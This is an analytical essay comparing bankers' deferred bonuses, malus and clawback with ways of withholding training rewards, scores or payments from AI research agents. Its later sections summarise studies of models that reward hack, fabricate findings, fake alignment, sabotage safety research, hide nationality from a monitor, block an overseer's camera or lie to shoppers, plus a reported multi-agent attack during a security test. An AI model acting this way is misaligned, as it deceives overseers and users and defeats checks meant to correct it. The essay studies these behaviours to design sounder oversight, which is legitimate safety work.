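Evidence on clawback comes mostly from companies outside banking. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that chose to adopt clawback for executives whose accounts later proved wrong. Managers then did less to inflate reported profits through accounting choices, such as when to record income and costs, but did more to raise profits by changing what the company spent, for example by cutting research. The total amount of manipulation did not fall.

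Suppose a company is about to miss its profit target by $5 million. The chief executive could record some of next year's sales early, but if the auditors found this later, the company would reclaim part of the bonus. Cutting $5 million from the research budget would also meet the target. The accounts would be correct, so the company would have no grounds to reclaim the bonus, even though the cut might hurt the company more than recording the sales early.

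The American clawback rule of 2022 has the same gap. British clawback has wider triggers, so a banker would find it harder to do something equally profitable that those triggers don't cover. A banker could still make loans that follow the bank's written policy but are likely to go bad in a recession, and a later inquiry might find no fault.

The companies in the study chose to adopt clawback and may have been under pressure over their accounts at the time, so closer scrutiny by auditors could have caused some of the shift. The shift is still a plausible response to any penalty with a narrow trigger. A researcher who counted only accounting errors would have concluded that clawback was working.

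### Separating deferral from the bonus cap

The bonus cap can work against deferral by moving pay into salaries, which a bank can't cancel later.

In 2011, British banks paid their material risk takers below senior management an average of about £2.60 in variable pay for every £1 of fixed pay, according to data from De Angelis and colleagues. After the bonus cap took effect in 2014, the ratio dropped below one to one. For a banker paid £1 million in total, the bonus would have fallen from about £722,000 to £500,000 or less. If the bank deferred the same share of the bonus, the amount it could later cancel would have fallen by at least 31%.

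Banks made up for lost bonuses. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found that banks in 14 EU countries compensated executives well enough that the most talented generally did not leave. Sakalauskaite and Harris found a similar adjustment in Britain in later years. When someone's bonus came close to the 200% limit, their fixed pay grew about 5% more in the next year than that of comparable colleagues, while their total pay grew at about the same rate. Most of the increase came as allowances tied to the person's role. Only about 4% of staff were this close to the limit in a given year, though many more may have had their pay rearranged when the cap began.

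*Does the bonus cap work?*, a Bank of England staff review by Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, found no clear evidence that the cap had curbed risk-taking. They also point out that the cap in their laboratory experiment limited a participant's total pay. The real cap doesn't, so the experiment probably overstates how well it works.

#### What happened when Britain removed the cap

Britain abolished the bonus cap in October 2023, and the EU kept it. De Angelis and colleagues used this difference to compare British and EU banks from 2021 to 2025. They compared the cost of insuring against default for 16 British and 44 EU banks, share prices for 6 British and 27 EU banks, and pay for 8 British and 34 EU banks.

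Insuring against default by British banks did not become significantly more expensive, and the banks' shares did not lose more on the worst days. But their shares became more sensitive to the overall market, as measured by beta, which rose by about 0.3 after the government announced its plan in September 2022 and was still about 0.2 higher after regulators confirmed it a year later. British banks also borrowed more relative to their assets, and their return on equity fell by 2.6 percentage points compared with EU banks.

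Top managers' total pay rose about 19% relative to pay at EU banks. Their variable pay rose 32% and their fixed pay fell 15%. De Angelis and colleagues think banks competed harder for staff once they could offer larger bonuses. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value*, an earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog with pay data up to 2024, reported no change in fixed pay. The results could change again, because only seven British and six EU banks had published their 2025 figures in time for the latest version.

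The absence of larger losses is weaker evidence than it seems. The study measures a bank's worst 5% of days over a rolling year, which is only about 12 days. A bank with a hidden risk of a huge loss once in twenty years would look normal on this measure in most years, for the same reason that the trader's three-year record looked good. The price of default insurance should reflect such risks better, because investors have to think ahead when they set it, and that price did begin to drift upwards for British banks in early 2025.

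The rise in beta is also hard to interpret. The first announcement was part of the "mini-budget" that caused turmoil in British markets, and the share-price results depend on six British banks. De Angelis and colleagues find that the result holds if British and EU banks were diverging for other reasons by up to a tenth as much as their largest divergence before the announcement, but this is not a demanding test.

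According to De Angelis and colleagues, a later version of the study by Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner found that the market risk of EU banks rose relative to American banks after the EU introduced the cap in 2014. Market risk therefore appeared to rise both when the cap was introduced and when Britain removed it. Both effects could be real, because the cap hardly affected pay at most EU banks outside Britain, but more likely at least one of the studies measured the effect of something else, such as the aftermath of the euro crisis.

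For most of the period after the cap's removal, senior managers at British banks still had deferral periods of up to seven years. Deferral may therefore partly explain why larger bonuses did not lead to larger rare losses. That would fit the simulation by Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, in which deferral reduces rare losses but has little effect on ordinary volatility. Stricter capital rules could have had the same effect, and De Angelis and colleagues mention those rather than deferral as a possible explanation.

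### What deferral and clawback did on their own

The threat of malus probably makes people somewhat more careful when cautious work also earns a bonus. This is the most reliable finding about any single contract term because the Bank of England experiments used random assignment, though they involved only small sums and short delays. There is no comparable evidence that a seven-year wait makes bankers more careful than a four-year one, and these studies cannot test the theoretical prediction that a very long wait backfires.

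There is even less evidence on clawback in banks. None of the bank studies separates its effect from those of the other pay rules, and banks have used it so rarely that there may be little effect to measure. The study of ordinary companies suggests that clawback can change what managers do without making them more honest overall.

The 2025 British reform could provide a better test. It shortened the time senior managers wait for their deferred bonuses and exempted many lower-paid risk takers from deferral. A researcher could compare people just above and just below the limits for the exemption, who should otherwise be similar. But banks can choose which side of a limit someone falls on. In the data from 2014 to 2019, bonuses already cluster just under 100% and 200% of fixed pay.

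Such a comparison would also need a measure of risk for each person instead of each bank. A commenter on the post by Harris and colleagues suggested counting how often traders break their bank's internal risk limits. These breaches are much more common than bank failures, and a bank could count them for each trader. This count would exclude dangerous positions that stay within the limits, but a study of a few thousand traders could produce an answer within a few years.

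## What an AI research agent can be paid and can lose

A banker with a deferred bonus knows what could cancel it and can act accordingly. Participants in the malus experiments also knew, which is presumably why they took less risk. An AI research agent may not know the terms of its research credit, or may not care about them. Whether deferral, malus and clawback affect the agent depends on the form the credit takes.

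A developer can give an agent a training reward, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A laboratory or a market can keep a score for each agent and use it to decide which agents get tasks or computing budget. Someone can also pay the agent money, or promise to pay it later.

| Form of credit | Deferral | Malus | Clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The developer stores the agent's work and postpones the update to the weights | The developer never makes the update | The developer returns to earlier weights, penalises the behaviour later or tries to make the model unlearn it |
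| Score | A claim adds no points until someone has checked it | The claim never adds points | The agent loses the points, and gets less work or computing afterwards |
| Money or promises | The payment waits in escrow | The payer keeps the money | The payer recovers the money from the agent or its owner |

### How a developer can withhold a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a scorer rewards each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a research question and only one reports a significant result. The scorer gives that attempt 1 and the others 0. A common method subtracts the average reward, here 0.25, from each reward, so training pushes the model towards the successful attempt with strength 0.75 and away from each of the others with strength 0.25.

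If a replication then fails, all four attempts should have received 0, and the model should not have been updated on them. A developer who had deferred the reward could still discard the four stored attempts, which is all malus means here. Deferral has a drawback even when the replication succeeds, because the model has usually changed by then and may learn less from an older version's attempts.

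Clawback is much harder because the faulty update changed the weights that produced every later attempt, so the developer can't simply subtract it. Restoring a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the update, removes the update completely, along with everything the model has learned since. If the faulty reward came at update 100 and the replication failed at update 600, the developer has to repeat 500 updates. A later penalty, or an attempt to make the model unlearn one behaviour, keeps the rest of the training but may miss some of what the reward changed.

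Malus on a training reward prevents the update that would have made the bad behaviour more common. It works even if the model has no information about the rule, so it avoids a weakness of malus in banking, which works only if bankers believe the threat.

The check must still catch enough fabricated findings. Suppose an honest agent reports a finding that passes the check 20% of the time and otherwise reports no result, while a fabricated finding passes 30% of the time. If a pass earns 1 and everything else earns 0, fabrication earns 0.3 on average and honest work earns 0.2, so training will make fabrication more common. With a penalty of 0.2 for each failed claim, fabrication would earn only 0.16 on average, while honest work would still earn 0.2.

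### Whether later training can undo a rewarded trick

Rewarding a model for cheating can change more than how often it cheats. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models trained on coding tasks in which they could earn the reward by exploiting flaws in the task instead of solving it (described in Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). Models that learned to cheat this way also began to pretend to share their developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, though none of this had earned the reward. This kind of spread from a narrow lesson to broad misbehaviour is known as emergent misalignment.

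*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a LessWrong post, lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's experiments: preventing the hacking, varied safety training with human feedback, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that cheats. Jose and Stastny call this the most reliable of the three.

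Preventing the hack corresponds to malus, because the reward never changes the model's weights. Later safety training is closer to clawback, because the weights have already changed. Inoculation prompting stops the hacking from spreading to other behaviour, but the model still learns to hack, so nothing is taken back. A research agent trained this way might still produce false findings, even if it has no tendency towards sabotage.

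Jose and Stastny repeated the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect. An honest solution would fail, but the model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers. In runs where the model learned to hack, it did so almost every time by the end of training, which took only 24 updates. They then measured misalignment with an automated audit and two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to hack without inoculation prompts had average misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36. Models trained with the prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

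In another version, they first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model's answers then favored reward hacking, even when challenged. But after the model learned to hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents. So developers should not rely on a model's own statements to judge whether a correction worked.

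Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, also repeated Anthropic's work using open models. They acknowledge that low misalignment rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much about inoculation prompting. According to its title, the LessWrong post's own experiments produced reward hacking without egregious misalignment. The result may depend on the model or on how it first learned about the hacks.

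#### What later training hides

The best evidence on clawback by later training concerns insecure code, not reward hacking. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which made it broadly misaligned. After they trained it further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. The rate for the original GPT-4o was 0%.

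The later training therefore removed most of the problem, and 0.41% is a low rate. Mixing good and bad examples from the start was less effective. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions when the prompt resembled the coding tasks, and to at most 0.4% when it didn't. For a research agent, research tasks are what resemble the original training, so a developer who wants to know whether a later correction worked should test the agent on those. A clean result in ordinary conversation could be misleading.

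Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues used it while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they gave the trained model the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, even though they had trained it on its own answers. In a separate study, Anthropic found that longer training sometimes reduced the protection from inoculation prompting.

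Restoring an earlier checkpoint avoids these problems only if the checkpoint predates the reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that when a model had learned to reward hack before reinforcement learning, it hacked much more during that training and carried the habit over to unfamiliar kinds of tasks. If a developer restores a checkpoint that already has the habit and repeats the same training, the habit will probably grow again. The developer would also have to correct the scorer, or the restored model could learn the same hack again.

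### Scores that decide who gets work

A score can affect even an agent that doesn't care about it, because the people or programs that hand out tasks use it. Suppose two agents share 1,000 hours of computing a month in proportion to their scores. Agent A has 60 points, 20 of them from a claim that no one has replicated, and agent B has 40. A gets 600 hours and B gets 400. If the score counted only replicated claims, each would have 40 points and get 500 hours.

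If the claim fails after six months, the laboratory can delete the 20 points immediately, but A has already used 600 hours more than it should have. The laboratory can recover those hours only by giving A less than its share later, for example 400 hours a month for the next six months. Banks do much the same when they reduce the next bonus of someone who still works for them. The extra hours may also have helped A make other claims that passed their checks, and A keeps the points for those.

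Deferral avoids most of this, but a new agent has no checked claims and so gets no computing to produce any. A small starting budget that doesn't depend on the score would help, but the owner of an agent with a poor record could abuse it by registering the same model under a new name. A loss of points matters only if a new identity costs more than the starting budget is worth.

### Who receives the credit

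A banker who is awarded a deferred bonus is still the same person when it vests. An AI agent is usually one of many copies of a model, and each copy stops when its task is finished. A copy that makes a claim in March will probably no longer be running when someone repeats the work in September.

For a training reward this hardly matters, because every later copy runs on the changed weights. But the model itself may not last long either. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed its two main versions from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gave 23 July 2026 as the closing date for the chat version in the API, the service through which other companies' software uses the models. By comparison, a banker under the new British rules waits a year for the first instalment of a deferred bonus.

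Other models last longer. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 is due to stay in the API until 23 October 2026. The reasoning model o3 was due to leave ChatGPT in August 2026 after 90 days' notice but stay in the API for now, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then brought it back because users asked for it. It is therefore hard to know in advance whether a model will still be in use when the check on its claim is complete.

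One way around this is for a successor to inherit the record of the model it replaces, including claims that haven't been checked yet. Similarly, under British buy-out rules, a banker's new employer must cut a replacement award if the old employer reports misconduct. But a successor with different weights may be a better or worse researcher, in which case its inherited score would mislead whoever assigns the work.

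The company that runs the agent is a more durable recipient because it outlives its models. It can also own money, and it decides how to train its agents and which claims to publish. If it loses a deferred fee whenever a claim fails, it has a reason to check the work before publishing it. This puts the company in the banker's position, with the agent closer to the trading strategy the banker chose.

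### Money and promises to the system itself

Some writers want AI systems to be paid directly. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that AI systems should have the right to hold property and enter contracts, whether or not they are conscious. Corporations already have these rights. Money might appeal more to an AI system that had some freedom to save and use it.

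The proposal closest to a deferred bonus is *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025). It builds on a plan in which an AI system promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people promise to compensate it afterwards. They pay only if they can verify that the system kept its promise and would spend the resources acceptably. The first condition is ordinary malus, but the second has no equivalent in banking, since a bank can't cancel a bonus because of how the banker plans to spend it.

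Deals with AI systems whose aims may conflict with those of their developers are not meant specifically for research claims. But escrowed research credit would share their main difficulty, which is that the system has to believe someone will pay. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that a system unsure of this will need more generous terms. If the system sees a 25% chance that people will keep their word, a promised payment has to be four times as large as a certain one to be worth the same. If there is also a 20% chance that a later check wrongly fails an honest claim, the promised payment has to be five times as large.

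An AI system has good reasons to doubt an offer of payment, which could be another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) explains that people routinely lie to AI systems to test them, and that developers control much of what the systems see. The paper sets out a policy that companies could adopt so that a model can trust an honest offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that feeling morally bound to keep such promises gives people another reason to keep them, which could make the promises more believable.

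Malus makes the payer harder to trust, because a payer who can cancel the reward has an interest in finding fault. The Credit Suisse managers could ask a court to decide whether the government was entitled to their bonuses. An AI system would need an independent judge of its claims and a way to learn that the judge existed and was honest.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term, so that they don't depend on long-term promises. This makes sense when an AI distrusts its developer, but it conflicts with escrow, which delays payment because many false findings come to light only later. Several small payments, each tied to a quick check, might be a workable compromise.

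### Whether models mind waiting

Deferral is costly in a bank because bankers are impatient, and several studies have tested whether language models are too. These studies usually make a model choose repeatedly between rewards of different sizes at different dates, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. If a model chooses $1,000 now as often as $2,000 in two years, a dollar in two years is worth 50 cents to it today.

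GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, a pattern that is also common in people. In the standard formula, a reward x after a delay d has a present value of

V = x / (1 + kd),

where k measures impatience. If k is 0.1 a month, $1,000 is worth $909 when it is one month away, $500 at ten months and $333 at twenty. The first months of delay therefore matter most. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

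Other studies differ on how impatient models are. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 chose between rewards by their timing, and by their size only when the timing was the same. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested was more impatient than people over delays from a month to 50 years. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no consistent discounting in most of the models it tested, including several that reason at length before they answer.

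The answers may also reflect what models have read about people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model switched from a sooner payment to a later one and explained the choice by how "humans tend to value" such rewards. The money in these questions is hypothetical, so a model loses nothing by choosing badly. Using a figure from these studies as the manager's impatience, Δr, in the formula for the best payout date would be a mistake.

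A training reward can be delayed without requiring patience from the model. Developers often use a discount rate in training, but it applies to steps within a task. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives 100 steps after an action counts for 37% of its value. If the developer stores a finished attempt for a year and then rewards it, the reward can still count in full. The delay burdens the developer, who can't use the result to improve the model until the check is complete.

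### Feedback after the consequences

Delaying a training reward can improve it by letting the evaluator see what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy. Developers usually train such systems on ratings that people give right after a conversation. These ratings depend on how well people expect things to turn out, so a chatbot can raise them by making people too optimistic.

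In simplified notation, if U(s) is how good the outcome s is for the user, an immediate rating follows

Σ b(s | conversation) × U(s),

where b is the user's belief after talking to the chatbot. A rating in hindsight follows

Σ P(s) × U(s),

where P comes from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting the user's needs, and the outcome is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot persuades the user that the chance is 90%, the immediate value is 0.8, while the expected value in hindsight is −0.6. Flattering the product raises the first figure and leaves the second unchanged.

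Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking for feedback. The advisers were small versions of Llama, and a larger Llama model simulated the user, the evaluator and the world. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between conversations. The advisers trained on immediate feedback learned to make false claims, such as saying that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. User satisfaction rose during their training, while the real value to users fell.

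They then tested two of the trained models with 200 people, who talked to a chatbot, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the service. Afterwards, buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, rated the service again, and chose whether to return it.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
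| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

(True utility is 0 if the person buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.)

The two chatbots got almost identical first ratings, so a developer who checked only those would have had no reason to prefer either. The hindsight training also helped on some other tasks. Although it covered only shopping, it raised the model's average from 0.44 to 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better. The model trained on immediate feedback averaged 0.43.

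This is the best experimental support for escrowed training rewards, but the check was unusually easy because the simulation had a table of every product's true features, which the chatbot couldn't alter. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some real situations involve long chains of events that a simple simulation would not capture.

### How long horizons can teach cheating

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry about the opposite danger. If an agent earns credit for what happens many steps later, it can learn to use the early steps to corrupt the final evaluation. Their proposal is called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action so as to maximise

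r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the current action, the later terms are the rewards for later steps, and γ is the discount factor. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train it to maximise only

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing in training from an early action that quietly makes a later reward easier to get.

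In their first experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then a program to pass them. Writing the tests earned a reward if they were correct, even if they covered very little. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests (for example, tests that all had the same answer) and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.

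In their second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given two applicants with identical finances, for example, it described the Welsh one favourably and the English one with doubts. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without access to nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

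In the third experiment, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. Each block earned 1 point and each step cost 0.01. The honest route took 10 steps and earned 0.9, while blocking the camera first and pushing in both blocks took 30 steps and earned 1.7. An agent that looked only one step ahead never learned to block the camera, but it became more likely to do so as the researchers made it look further ahead.

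#### When the later check repeats the trick

RLHS and MONA seem to give opposite advice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that RLHS addresses flattery, which takes only one step, and that outcome-based feedback can bring back cheating over several steps. To show this, they trained a loan agent one step at a time but based its approval feedback on the decision of a separate, fixed copy of the model that read the agent's summary. The agent again learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its writing.

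In RLHS, the chatbot could influence what the user bought, but not whether the product had the promised features. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the copy that produced the outcome read what the agent had written, and the outcome measure rewarded the use of nationality. A later check is therefore much safer if the agent's work can't influence how someone carries out the check.

Most replications are somewhere in between. A laboratory that reruns the agent's code and data may reproduce a hidden error without noticing it. A laboratory that collects new data and writes its own code is less likely to do so, though it still relies on the agent's description of the experiment. An agent that also proposes the terms of the replication is in the same position as the Gemini model that wrote its own tests, and may learn to choose terms that are correct but easy to meet.

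The delay before a reward is also separate from its horizon, which is how many earlier steps the reward applies to. A developer can wait a year for a replication and then apply the result only to the step in which the agent stated its claim. Another developer can score an agent within seconds and apply that score to a thousand earlier steps. MONA warns against the second kind of training, however short the wait. A research agent could get delayed credit for whether its claim is true, while a reviewer judges its choice of replication terms before anyone knows the result.

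MONA does nothing to prevent an agent from fabricating a result in a single step. It can also keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, which is a loss in research. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct cheating.

In July 2026, during a security test, a large group of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although they were supposed to work separately. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with METR, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. If research agents behave like this, a long hold period gives them more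 time to study how their work is checked, and cancelling one copy's credit may do little to deter the others.

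## How long research credit should be held

British regulators justified a four-year wait for bonuses partly with data showing that about 70% of bad decisions came to light within four years. Designers of escrowed research credit could likewise measure how long false claims take to surface, choose what share of them to catch, and set the hold period to match. But the delays vary so much between kinds of research that a single period would be far too long for some claims and too short for others.

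### How long errors in papers take to surface

The easiest delay to measure is the time between a paper's publication and its retraction, when the journal formally withdraws it. *Retractions in Rheumatology* covers about 380 retractions, with a median delay of 18 months. Holding credit for three years would have caught 69% of these papers before the credit was released, and holding it for five years would have caught 82%.

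Retractions seem to come faster in other fields. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, 87% of the retractions came within two years. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, on ear, nose and throat medicine, found a median delay of one year, though the slowest took 29. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* found a median delay of about two years and seven months for retractions that involved conflicts of interest.

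The short delays are partly misleading. Of the 271 nursing papers that journals retracted in 2023, 222 had come out the year before, and journals withdrew many of them in bulk. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* found a similar cluster among 335 retracted papers about AI, about 82% of which came from special issues. In a mass retraction, the delay depends on when the publisher decided to look, not on how hard the errors were to find. Recent papers also can't have long delays yet. In *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, papers published later tended to have shorter delays (a correlation of −0.56), as this bias would produce.

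In one way, the figures for time to retraction overstate how long credit should be held, because they include the journal's investigation. Banks handle the same problem by freezing a bonus as soon as someone raises a concern. With a similar freeze, the hold period for research would only have to be long enough for someone to raise a concern.

The more serious problem is that the figures leave out errors nobody ever finds. If journals eventually retract only half of their false papers, a three-year hold in rheumatology would catch about 35% of the false ones, and extending it to five years would raise that to only about 41%.

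### Checking instead of waiting

A scheduled check can expose many more false studies than a longer wait. If a laboratory repeats every study within six months and exposes 70% of the false ones, it catches twice as many as three years of waiting would in the rheumatology example. With such a check, the hold period should end when the check is complete, or on a fixed date if nobody carries it out.

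The quickest check is to run the agent's code again on the same data. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing for experiments, to carry out whole research projects. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and spent less than half of the $3,000. Rerunning a finished analysis should be easier than carrying out a whole project, so a hold of a few days is probably enough to check that the code produces the reported numbers, although Kirgis and colleagues did not time any reruns.

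A replication with new data takes at least as long as collecting the data. If a medical trial followed its patients for two years, repeating it takes at least two years, however quickly an agent analyses the results.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Formalisation means translating a proof into such a language.

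Checking a proof can be very fast once it is in Lean. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had developed the proof, which had 17 million lines of code, with the company's Claude model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two Lean organisations certified it a day later. The verifiers also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

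Formalisation itself can take longer. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 to formalise and verify it (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). A proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, took 37 days to formalise. Both times are still much shorter than the delay before a typical retraction.

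#### What a machine check leaves open

Lean checks only what is written in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the right factors and returned a valid proof. The check confirmed the theorem but not the original argument.

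OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has a similar mismatch. One of its lemmas bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input, but the matching Lean code uses five, so the Lean result is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A payer could credit this theorem immediately and withhold credit for the paper's lemmas and explanations until someone has read them.

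A correct theorem can also be weaker than the result that was announced. OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October but left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced by the proof before releasing it. The committee later released the Lean code with an assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, then argued that OpenAI had claimed too much. The official description of the prize problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also proves further properties.

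Woit is a harsh critic of the project, but the order of events is a problem even if he is wrong about the theorem. According to a company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI held the result back until the formalisation was finished. It then took public credit before outsiders could see the proof. Under an escrow system, the proof would instead be public from the start while the credit was held back.

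Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions that the person who runs a website about the problems had missed (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). In a later case, Scientific American reported that experts spent days on a nearly 250-page paper of results by OpenAI's Astra model and found that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. Credit for originality should therefore be held for at least a few weeks, so that specialists have time to object.

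### Proofs that experts have to read

More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof. OpenAI had acknowledged in an earlier post, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that research-level mathematics is hard to verify without expert review.

The first errors surfaced within a day of release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, which also broke a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

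The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an estimate of the final error rate, because the errors found first were probably the easiest to find. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Checking has been slow since then for at least one of the best-known results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. In late November a number theorist told the Financial Times that the result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. The proof had still not passed checking, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Poor writing adds to the delay. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician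 who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that major results usually need months or years of expert review. Holding credit until that review ends would give agents a useful incentive to formalise their proofs, which could get them the credit sooner. The three withdrawals also suggest that a payer shouldn't release credit for a paper until the results it depends on have passed their own checks.

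Claims about how an agent found a result need a separate hold. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland thinks people should treat this as unverified until others can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A Lean proof can't verify OpenAI's claim because it doesn't show how many attempts or how much human help came before it.

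Mathematics already has a long hold period for its most famous prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each for seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. A solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, win general acceptance, and wait at least two years after publication before the institute considers an award (International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). The wait is sensible for a proof that people have to read, and for Alpöge's proof it would mainly give people time to understand it. The institute's president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and by December the institute had not decided whether to award him the prize (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

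### Answers to open-ended questions

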